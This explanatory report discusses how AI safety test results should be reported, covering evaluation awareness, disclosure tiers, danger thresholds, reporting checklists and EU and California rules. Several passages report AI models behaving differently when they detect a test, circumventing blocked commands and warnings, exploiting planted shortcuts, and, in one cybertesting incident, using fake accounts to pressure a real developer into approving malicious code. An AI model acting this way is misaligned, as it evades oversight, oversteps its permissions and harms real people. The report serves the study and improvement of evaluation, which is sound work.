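A model can recognize a test from its setup even when the items have been kept secret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists clues such as synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behavior. A new private test could contain all three. In separate research, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight, across many kinds of task, as they went through training meant to improve their capabilities.

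A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal all of its awareness of being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use of Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they voiced awareness of being tested more often there (in 57.0–83.7% of cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% in real use).

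The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warning itself for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. The test was still somewhat informative, since models that scored better on it tended to do better in real use.

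Evaluation awareness can therefore raise or lower a score. For a client, the worst case is an unsafe model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If half of unsafe systems could do this reliably, 52.5% of them would pass the private test in the earlier example instead of 5%. The client's confidence after a pass would then fall from 95% to 64%, even though no item had leaked and the vendor had published everything.

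More realistic tests are a partial remedy. Williams and colleagues found that models thought they were being evaluated about as often in tests built from real ChatGPT conversations as in real use, whereas the rates differed for traditional tests. This works less well for agents, because simulated tools can reveal that they are in a test. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings so that they can look for test awareness that the models don't write down.

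Developers could also report how much evaluation awareness changes behavior. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its automated safety audits and linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card offers little or no estimate of how far the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the published results up or down.

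### Matching the claim to what others can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, researchers share more evidence for claims that matter more, but that in AI safety the reverse is often true. They call this reversal the "evidential inversion". Researchers reporting a result on a standard image-recognition benchmark usually release their code, model and test set. A developer that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons may publish a few paragraphs about the results and no protocol. Outsiders can trace almost none of the method behind conclusions about risks to society as a whole.

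Their ratings of each kind of claim are judgments, and one is questionable. They give a pass rate on HarmBench as an example of a safety result with low reproducibility, but HarmBench's prompts are public, so anyone who knows the model version and the grader can rerun it. The argument that safety results are hard to reproduce is more convincing for tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and outside institutes ran their own evaluations, but Anthropic redacted key sections and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

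Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to limit what a paper may claim according to what its authors share.

| Disclosure tier | What the authors share | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything needed to rerun the test, including items, code, scoring rules and model version | Full empirical support |
| Controlled | The same material, but only with a confidential panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary | Strong but qualified support |
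| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, with no claim that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release |

In every tier, the authors must state which version they tested, in what environment, and with which safeguards and other components. They must also state what remains uncertain. A claim without this information counts as limited, no matter what else they disclose.

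The paper uses an invented submission to show how the tiers would work. In it, a confidential panel reviews 2,400 private prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and finds adequate support for the claim that a model stays below a danger threshold. The panel adds that the model grader disagreed with most human reviewers on about 8% of a sample, and that nobody tested the model as an agent or checked for evaluation awareness. The submission also includes a record of 90 days without a serious incident, but only as background.

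The example vendor's public result would belong in the public tier if the vendor released its grader and settings. Its private result could reach the controlled tier if an outside evaluator examined the items and the run. The vendor could arrange such a review confidentially, and under these rules it could not use the 0.3% to argue that the assistant is safe enough until it did.

The tiers limit how strong a claim can be, but they don't measure the weight of the evidence for it. Anyone can reproduce a score on a leaked public benchmark, yet that score had a weight of only 1.4 in the earlier example. A panel-reviewed private test could have a weight of 19. A reader who knows the tier still needs to know how often unsafe systems would pass the test.

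One objection to the proposal is that some safety tests are too dangerous to share. Confidential review mostly answers this objection, and Vishwarupe and colleagues note that medical ethics boards and classified research already use it. The restricted tier is harder to defend, because a secret test related to weapons might be the most informative evidence anyone has. A result that nobody can check still has some weight if its developer has a record of publishing bad news. But readers can't easily estimate that weight, and giving developers full credit for unchecked results would reward secrecy. The ceiling seems reasonable for public claims, though a regulator that has examined the test could draw a stronger conclusion.

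Critics may also say that rerunning a test can't show how a model will behave in deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree, but reply that a statement of scope at least makes the uncertainty traceable. This benefit is modest, since two laboratories could still reproduce the same misleading score if the model recognized the test both times.

Their reply to the objection that companies can publish elsewhere is less convincing. They say that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that refusing to share evidence even confidentially is informative. But developers publish much of the evidence for their release decisions in system cards, which don't go through a conference. The same tiers would probably have more effect if regulators or large buyers used them.

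Finally, the panel could leak secrets or be too close to the companies. The proposal would draw its members mainly from independent academics, staff of government institutes and outside evaluators, and exclude anyone who had co-written a paper with the authors in the past five years. It would begin with at most five papers per cycle, at 40–60 hours of work each. Those safeguards look sensible, but the pool of experts is small, and five papers would cover few of the models that companies release.

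### Results without a stated threshold

A company can report an accurate result and still draw a conclusion that the result doesn't support. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made this criticism of reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies had tested whether their models had dangerous abilities, so a low score would be reassuring. Stein-Perlman found that the scores often looked high and the companies mostly didn't explain why they took these scores as evidence of safety.

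OpenAI, for example, reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to the company's danger threshold but had not crossed it. It did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison.

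Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies had not tried hard enough to draw out what their models could do. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude Sonnet, while the outside evaluator METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model more likely to get a low score, which reduces the evidential weight of that score. If no score would have led a company to call its model dangerous, safe and dangerous models would all have passed, and a pass would have a weight of 1, meaning it was no evidence of safety.

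OpenAI now says that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI therefore no longer relies on low scores to rule out those thresholds, and its case for release depends much more on its safeguards, which need different tests.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes findings from METR, but the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still could not tell what results would have crossed the next biology or cybersecurity threshold. The blogger nonetheless agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology, so a poorly explained conclusion isn't necessarily wrong.

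The commentary also disputes a claim about research speed. Anthropic said it believed that using Mythos 5.2 internally had not doubled the speed of its AI research, which would have crossed a threshold. The commentary cites an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. That estimate is for a somewhat more capable internal model, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, but because the interval includes 2, it is weak evidence that the model didn't. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models.

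### When a bad result outweighs a good one

In the example of the leaked test, a pass raises the client's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%. Unsafe systems fail 30% of the time and safe ones 5%, so an unsafe system is six times as likely to fail. In general, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass whenever unsafe systems pass more often than safe systems fail. Leaked items and models that behave well only under test both raise the pass rate of unsafe systems, so they weaken passes as evidence much more than failures.

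A vendor's motives also matter. If a vendor publishes a bad result from a test that only it has seen, the client has little reason to suspect that the vendor chose that result to look safer, although the vendor may have published a mild failure and withheld a serious one.

A bad result can reveal a lot, as an incident in July 2026 shows. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

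Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test and found that the model often reasoned that these people were part of the simulation, which might have excused its behavior, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains this. The earlier model's bad result is therefore easier to interpret than the newer models' good ones.

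A pass is stronger evidence than a failure when safe systems often fail. Suppose the items are so hard, or the grader raises so many false alarms, that 60% of safe systems fail along with 95% of unsafe ones. A failure then lowers the client's confidence that a system is safe from 50% to 39%, while a pass raises it to 89%. OpenAI's test of respect for warnings may be an example, since the models did better in real use.

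Whether a result is bad depends on the claim. If even one of the example vendor's six failures is genuine, it disproves the claim that the assistant never responds unsafely. The 1,000 clean public items could not have proved that claim. But if the vendor claims only a failure rate below 1% on requests like these, 6 failures in 2,000 is a good result, and the client should check it for leaks, easy items and selection as closely as it would check the public result of zero failures.

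## Stating the result with its caveats

The example vendor has two results, and several doubts about them, to report to a client who will probably read one page. "6 unsafe responses in 2,000" is accurate, but the client can't tell from it whether the test was hard, whether the vendor had trained the assistant on it, or whether the assistant's filters were on. Anthropic made a similar point in its November 2026 advice on building safety tests, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

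### Two checklists

Every safety result should include the exact version of the system tested, the test date, the definition of a failure, and the counts behind any percentage. The other caveats depend on whether the reader can see the test items.

For a private number:

| What to state | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the items, and who holds them | The writers may have chosen requests the assistant handles well, or the training team may have seen them. |
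| Whether results steered training | If engineers trained on the failures, the score doesn't show how the assistant handles new requests. |
| How often the vendor has used the set, and on how many versions | The best of many versions looks safer than it is. |
| The number of items and their sources | Ten variants of one trick are weaker evidence than ten different tricks. |
| The grader's accuracy | When failures are rare, a few grading mistakes can double the rate or halve it. |
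| The interval | The true rate may be several times the measured one. |
| Whether safeguards were on | A result for the bare model may not describe the product. |
| Who else has run the test | The reader may assume that an outsider has checked the score. |

For a public number:

| What to state | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The benchmark, its version and the part used | Two scores under the same name may come from different items. |
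| The harness | Faulty code can make a system look safer, for example by counting empty replies as safe. |
| The settings, including attempts per item and filters | More attempts raise the attack success rate, and filters usually lower it. |
| The contamination checks and their results | The system may have trained on the items. |
| Whether the benchmark is saturated | A zero means little in a comparison if most systems get one. |
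| Whether the score is the vendor's own | The reader may take it for an independent result. |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much it can matter to state which safeguards were in place during a test. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, where they could cause harm, for example by sending money without permission. It ran the tests with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's with it.

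### Where the items come from

No single standard contains both checklists. The items on settings and uncertainty overlap with STREAM, a 2025 standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. As Angulo and colleagues describe it, STREAM covers prompts, sampling, tools, resource limits, the number of runs and confidence intervals. It has no criterion for contamination and doesn't require separate results for different kinds of question.

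Draft AI 800-2, from the US standards agency NIST, covers benchmarks that software can run and grade. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cited it as a draft in its July guide, and it still appears to be one.

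One of the draft's practices is to report qualified claims, which are worded to include the limits of the evidence. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, supports this and suggests further qualifications. An evaluator shouldn't present a single run as proof of reliable performance, and should say whether the system will work alone or with a person checking it. A client whose staff read every reply before it goes out can accept a higher failure rate than one whose assistant issues refunds by itself.

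*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines existing records about models, benchmarks and test runs on one site. Its design draws on 52 papers about evaluation and on interviews with people who run or use tests. For each score, the site shows whether the settings are recorded, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether other scores are comparable. It also traces a score to the part of the benchmark that produced it, such as tracing "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on one section of MATH-500, a version of that mathematics test.

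Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields to accompany each score:

- **Strata:** results for each kind of item, with counts and intervals.
- **Elicitation budget:** the harness and its version, the resources allowed, the number of attempts, and how the tester combined them.
- **Contamination controls:** a separate entry for each of the five routes by which answers can reach a model.
- **Regeneration:** whether the benchmark's owner has published the procedure for making new items.

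The form's most useful feature is that testers can enter "unknown" for contamination, as long as they give a reason. The reason may be that nobody outside the model's developer could find out, that the tester didn't check, or that the answer is confidential. The client's response should depend on the reason. If the example vendor never tried rewording the public prompts, the client can ask it to. But if the vendor doesn't know what another company's model was trained on, the client would have to ask that company.

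The form can't stop a tester from making a false entry. Even an honest tester can claim too much, as the paper's own example shows. The example marks answers acquired during the test as "controlled" because the network was off and people had reviewed the transcripts. But nobody had monitored the boundary of the test environment, so the entry should be "unknown" under the form's rules.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), another NIST draft, has the most relevant advice on private test sets. Under the draft, a provider that can't disclose a test set should still describe the characteristics readers are likely to need, but the description need only go as far as the provider's objectives allow. A provider could therefore use commercial secrecy to justify saying very little. The template also covers only the model itself, so a provider that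 relies on separate filters has to describe them elsewhere.

Anthropic's November advice supports the items on grading and uncertainty. Ryan reports that the company wants developers to prioritize defining what they want to measure before testing, checking model graders against human judgment, and reporting uncertainty. Anthropic also recommends measuring refusals of harmless requests alongside compliance with harmful ones, and testing longer conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. The items about steering and reuse follow from the research on how holdout sets become less reliable with repeated use.

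Most of this guidance is for tests of what a model can do. The International Network's guide explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, which is what the example vendor measured. The questions in the guidance also apply well to safety tests, but some of the terms need adapting. For example, the elicitation budget in a safety test includes the number of tries an attacker gets.

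### What real documents leave out

Model reports omit many of these details. In 2025 Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti used STREAM to compare three of the more detailed reports from that spring, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on examples of test items and on how the developer had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

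Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, of which 38 counted toward the results: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 third-party reports.

| Information fully reported | System cards | Benchmark papers | Third-party reports | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for each kind of item | 0% | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| Elicitation budget | 0% | 21% | 14% | 13% |
| Controls against direct contamination | 0% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
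| Whether others can regenerate the test | 0% | 21% | 0% | 11% |

System cards disclose more than the zeros suggest. Every card gave some information about elicitation, though none gave enough to count as full reporting. The coders also judged each document only on the first ability score in its main text, so they would have missed a well-documented safety test later in the document. System cards cover dozens of tests, and Angulo and colleagues attribute the missing detail to lack of space, not concealment.

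The percentages are also uncertain because the coders often disagreed. Their median agreement across the eight items was 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because some items were almost always coded "absent", which lowers the measure even when coders agree. But agreement was also poor on whether documents reported results for each kind of item, so the 39% is one of the less reliable figures.

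A much larger set of records has similar gaps. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database doesn't capture. 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time, which is a good reason to say who ran a test.

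The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers disclosure more broadly, including training data and the effects of models after release. Companies' scores ranged from 14 to 95 out of 100 and averaged 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers changed the criteria and added companies between editions, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

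These omissions are so common that a client shouldn't treat a missing caveat as a sign of dishonesty, but the client also shouldn't assume the vendor did the check and forgot to mention it.

### OpenAI's correction to the Astra system card

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 3, 2026, and revised its alignment section six days later. According to the change log, OpenAI wanted to clarify which tests it had built after training the model and to say more about the limits of the results. The card now states that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

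Three of the tests measured whether models respect restrictions. The first counted attempts to get around a block after another model had just rejected a command as unsafe. In the second, the obstacle was a system warning, such as a message denying access. The third gave models very hard hacking problems and included a tempting shortcut planted in the test setup.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
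|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the planted shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have trained on them. The third test's independence from training is less clear. OpenAI developed it after the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on similar problems. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to target this test, but its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. Readers can therefore treat the zero as evidence that the training carried over to a new situation, but not as evidence about a model that had never learned to avoid cheating.

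The results show why OpenAI's warning about zeros was necessary. Astra never tried to get around a blocked command, but it tried to get around 19% of the warnings. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that Astra respects restrictions, and a fairly similar test would have proved them wrong.

For the tests in workplace software without the approval policy, the card's table gives Astra's rate of destructive actions as 0.0% but still omits the number of tasks, which a reader needs to interpret the zero. Zero failures in 100 independent tasks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 10,000 with a rate of up to about 0.03%.

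OpenAI dated its changes and described them at the top of the card, which is good practice. It did the same on September 22, when it replaced Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. A vendor should put a date and version number on its safety statement so that clients can tell whether they have the latest one. The NIST template by Amironesei and Dunietz requires a document version number in its default form for models.

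### The example vendor's statement

With some invented details filled in, the example vendor's statement might read:

> In October 2026 we tested version 3 of our customer-service assistant on two sets of harmful requests, with all filters on and one attempt per request. We counted a response as unsafe if it helped with fraud or revealed another person's data. On our private set, the assistant gave 6 unsafe responses to 2,000 requests (0.3%). It approved a refund to an impostor in 4 of 1,000 fraud requests and revealed a stranger's address in 2 of 1,000 privacy requests. Our staff wrote the set from 200 templates, based on customer conversations and our product rules, and an employee outside the training team holds it. We tested three versions of the assistant on this set and chose the one with the fewest failures. The training team saw only the totals and did not train on the items. People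 confirmed all six failures, but our automatic grader caught only 80 of 100 known unsafe responses, so it probably missed one or two. Allowing for that and for similarities between requests, we estimate a failure rate of about 0.4% on requests like these, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1% to 1.5%. No outside organization has run this test. On version 2 of a public benchmark [named here], which we ran ourselves with its published harness and our own grader, the assistant gave no unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts. This result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4% on such prompts. We did not tune the assistant on them, but we don't know whether the supplier of our underlying model did. Most recent assistants also score close to zero on this benchmark. The assistant refused 40 of 1,000 harmless requests (4%). Both safety tests consist of deliberate attempts at misuse, so neither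 measures the failure rate in ordinary conversations.

The estimate and its range use the earlier corrections for missed failures and related items. The measured failure rate is 0.3%, but the upper end of the range is above 1%, so the vendor shouldn't promise a rate below 1%.

The range doesn't account for the vendor choosing the best of three versions. If each version would fail 8 items on average, the best of the three would typically fail about 6, so the choice alone could make a true rate of 0.4% look like 0.3%. This effect is small compared with the rest of the uncertainty, but the client can judge that only because the vendor disclosed the number of versions.

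### Three sentences to correct

The sales team would probably prefer something shorter. One draft of its brochure says:

"0% unsafe on industry benchmarks."

The vendor ran only one benchmark, and the sentence leaves out the benchmark's name, the number of prompts and the possibility of contamination. It could also lead readers to assume that the assistant never gives unsafe responses in use. A better version is "In our own test, our assistant gave no unsafe responses to the 1,000 prompts in version 2 of [benchmark]. We don't know whether the assistant's underlying model was trained on those prompts."

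Another draft turns the private result around:

"Testing shows that our assistant is 99.7% safe."

Subtracting the failure rate from 100% makes the result look like a general property of the assistant, but it applies only to the 2,000 misuse attempts that the vendor's staff wrote. A client could easily read it as a promise that 99.7% of its customers' conversations will be safe. The vendor could write instead, "Our assistant gave unsafe responses to 6 of 2,000 misuse attempts that our staff wrote. No outsider has checked the test."

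The third concerns progress. Suppose version 2 of the assistant failed 12 of the same 2,000 items:

"Version 3 halves unsafe responses."

An accurate statement of the result is "Version 3 gave 6 unsafe responses and version 2 gave 12 on the same 2,000 items, a difference that chance could explain." If the versions were equally safe and their failures independent, 18 failures would split at least this unevenly about 24% of the time. If the vendor wants to advertise an improvement, it should test both versions on more items.

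### When the two numbers disagree

The vendor should report the two results separately. Combining them would give 6 failures in 3,000, or 0.2%, which describes neither test and depends on how many items each contained. The private result should come first because it is less likely to reflect contamination and covers requests closer to the client's business.

The vendor should then say which explanations for the gap it has checked. In this case it could write, "The private failure rate was higher. Chance could explain the difference, but the private requests may also be harder, and the underlying model may have trained on the public ones." It shouldn't say the public result confirms the private one, since an assistant that had memorized the public prompts would also have had a failure rate of zero on them.

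A larger gap calls for stronger wording. If the assistant had failed 60 of the 2,000 private items, chance could not plausibly explain the difference between 3% and zero. The vendor should then base its claim on the 3% and mention the public score only with a warning that it didn't predict performance on the private test.

The assistant can also do better on the private evaluation than on the public benchmark. If it failed 20 of 1,000 public prompts and none of the 2,000 private items, contamination of the public benchmark would be unlikely to explain the gap, because contamination usually makes a model look safer on the affected benchmark. The vendor should check whether its own items are too easy, whether its grader misses failures, and whether engineers have tuned the assistant on similar requests. Until it knows the cause, it should report the 2% public failure rate first.

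### When a private test replaces an older one

OpenAI has retired several tests because its models had become too good at them, including two that measured resistance to hidden instructions. It introduced its Production Benchmarks after its older safety tests had become relatively saturated. When it updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it added a note to the main text of the Astra card and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can compare the model's results on the old and new tests.

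The example vendor should do the same, so that nobody mistakes a harder test for a less safe assistant. If version 3 fails 20 of the 2,000 items in the new set and version 4 fails 14, the vendor could write:

> We replaced our private test in December 2026 because engineers had read many of its items. Out of 2,000 requests on each test, Version 3 gave 6 unsafe responses on the old test and 20 on the new one. Version 4 gave 14 on the new test. Results for different versions are comparable only when they come from the same test.

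If version 3 is no longer available, the vendor should start a new series of results and say that the old and new rates are not comparable, even if the new rate is lower.

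## Reporting to regulators

The example vendor's client has to judge the private result without seeing the test items. A regulator may be able to read them, check the transcripts and run the model, so a filing to a regulator can contain much stronger evidence than a brochure.

Most of the new rules apply to developers of the most powerful models, who are subject to the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Neither the three laws nor the accord specify whether a safety test must be private or public. The example vendor builds its assistant on another company's model, so these rules are more likely to apply to its supplier than to the vendor.

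### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing.

The two parts of that phrase can conflict. A public benchmark that every developer runs is highly standardized, but it no longer reflects the state of the art once it has leaked or become saturated. A new private test may be the best available, but it isn't standardized because nobody else uses it. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (November 2024) found that no standards existed to promote the quality of the evaluations the law required. The research organization RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model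 evaluations* in May 2025.

The EU's Code of Practice fills part of this gap. It is voluntary, and providers that don't sign it can show compliance in other ways. Under Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, evaluations must have three properties:

| Property | The Code's wording | A private number | A public number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" | Strong if the set is large and the items stayed out of training | Weak if the model trained on the items |
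| External validity | Results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment" | Depends on how closely the items resemble real use | Depends on the same thing |
| Reproducibility | "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" with the same data, code and conditions | Weak unless an outsider can run the test | Strong if the developer shares its harness and settings |

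A private test result can meet all three requirements without the provider publishing anything. Under the Code, evidence of reproducibility can be a successful re-run by an independent third party or the secure release of enough data and code to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Internal validity is harder to show for a public benchmark result, because the Code's examples of good evidence include keeping test data out of training. A provider would do best to submit both, using the private result to support the main claim and the public benchmark to give officials a test they can rerun immediately.

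Providers that sign the Code can't rely on scores alone. They must also carry out open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior, and they must normally bring in independent external evaluators. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, whereas two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had less than a week. Developers may not store or analyze the evaluators' prompts without permission, which addresses the concern that a private test leaks the first time it is run.

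Under the Code, an evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably fail this test. The Code doesn't specify whether a single paid contract would count as dependence.

A provider can skip the external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Contamination could undermine this comparison. Suppose the reference model's true score is 60%, but leaked items raised its measured score to 70%. A new model with an uncontaminated score of 68% would appear less capable even though it is more capable. The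 provider must also have no other reason to think the new model is riskier, but a private benchmark would protect better against this mistake.

### What goes into the EU's Model Report

Providers that sign the Code send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, along with how the provider ran and scored each test. This should prevent a provider from running 20 tests and reporting only the best one, if officials can find out about the other 19. The provider must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and which conditions would invalidate that conclusion. This answers the complaint that developers report results without saying what score would have worried them.

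The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is too few to check a test in which failures are rare. If the example vendor submitted five random transcripts from its 2,000 private items, they would have about a 1.5% chance of including any of its six failures. If 5% of the items were faulty, five samples would have only a 23% chance of including a faulty one, and officials would need 59 for a 95% chance. The AI Office can request a larger sample, and it should probably do so whenever a low failure rate is central to the case for release. Providers must also submit any transcripts that are important for understanding a risk.

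The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. Providers publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards.

The obligations took effect on August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), written just before that date, enforcement would begin on August 2, 2026, when the Commission could start to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. A compliance guide by RiskTemplate (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million.

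These powers depend on having enough experts to use them. The specialists who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They praised the AI Office's staff but warned that constant deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires much less detail about how developers test their models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill also lists the kinds of incident that qualify, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.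 A test of refund fraud like the example vendor's would not be a test of catastrophic risk under this definition.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can include in its system card. The law doesn't require the underlying tests to be public, private or reproducible, and it encourages but doesn't require developers to follow industry best practices. A short summary of a private or public test could therefore comply.

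Developers must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but they could comply by reporting that none were. They must still publish a safety framework describing their approach to using third parties. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits.

The statute bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The ban covers smaller frontier developers too, but the penalty clause mentions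 only large ones.

The law doesn't define "misleading", so how the ban applies to a test score is uncertain. If a developer ran 20 private tests of whether its model could help make a biological weapon, found worrying results in 19 and published only the reassuring one, the attorney general could plausibly argue that the published statement was misleading, even though it was accurate. A developer that unknowingly quoted a score from a leaked benchmark would have a better defense. But good faith alone isn't enough, so a developer that had never checked for contamination might struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

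SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't require them to file it with the state. California's Office of Emergency Services does receive confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks posed by a developer's internal use of its own models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. A legislative analysis of the bill lists removing these assessments from public disclosure among the changes made during drafting.

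*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, examines how California should implement SB 53, a year after its passage. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check what the companies report. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

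That conclusion seems right, and the problem is fairly serious for test results. SB 53 gives no agency a specific power to demand test items, read transcripts or run a model, so the state can do much less to verify a score than the EU can. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, both of which have a stake in how the law develops.

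California has begun to address the lack of verification. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for organizations that employ AI evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the leading companies and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both laws, warned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest.

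### New York's RAISE Act

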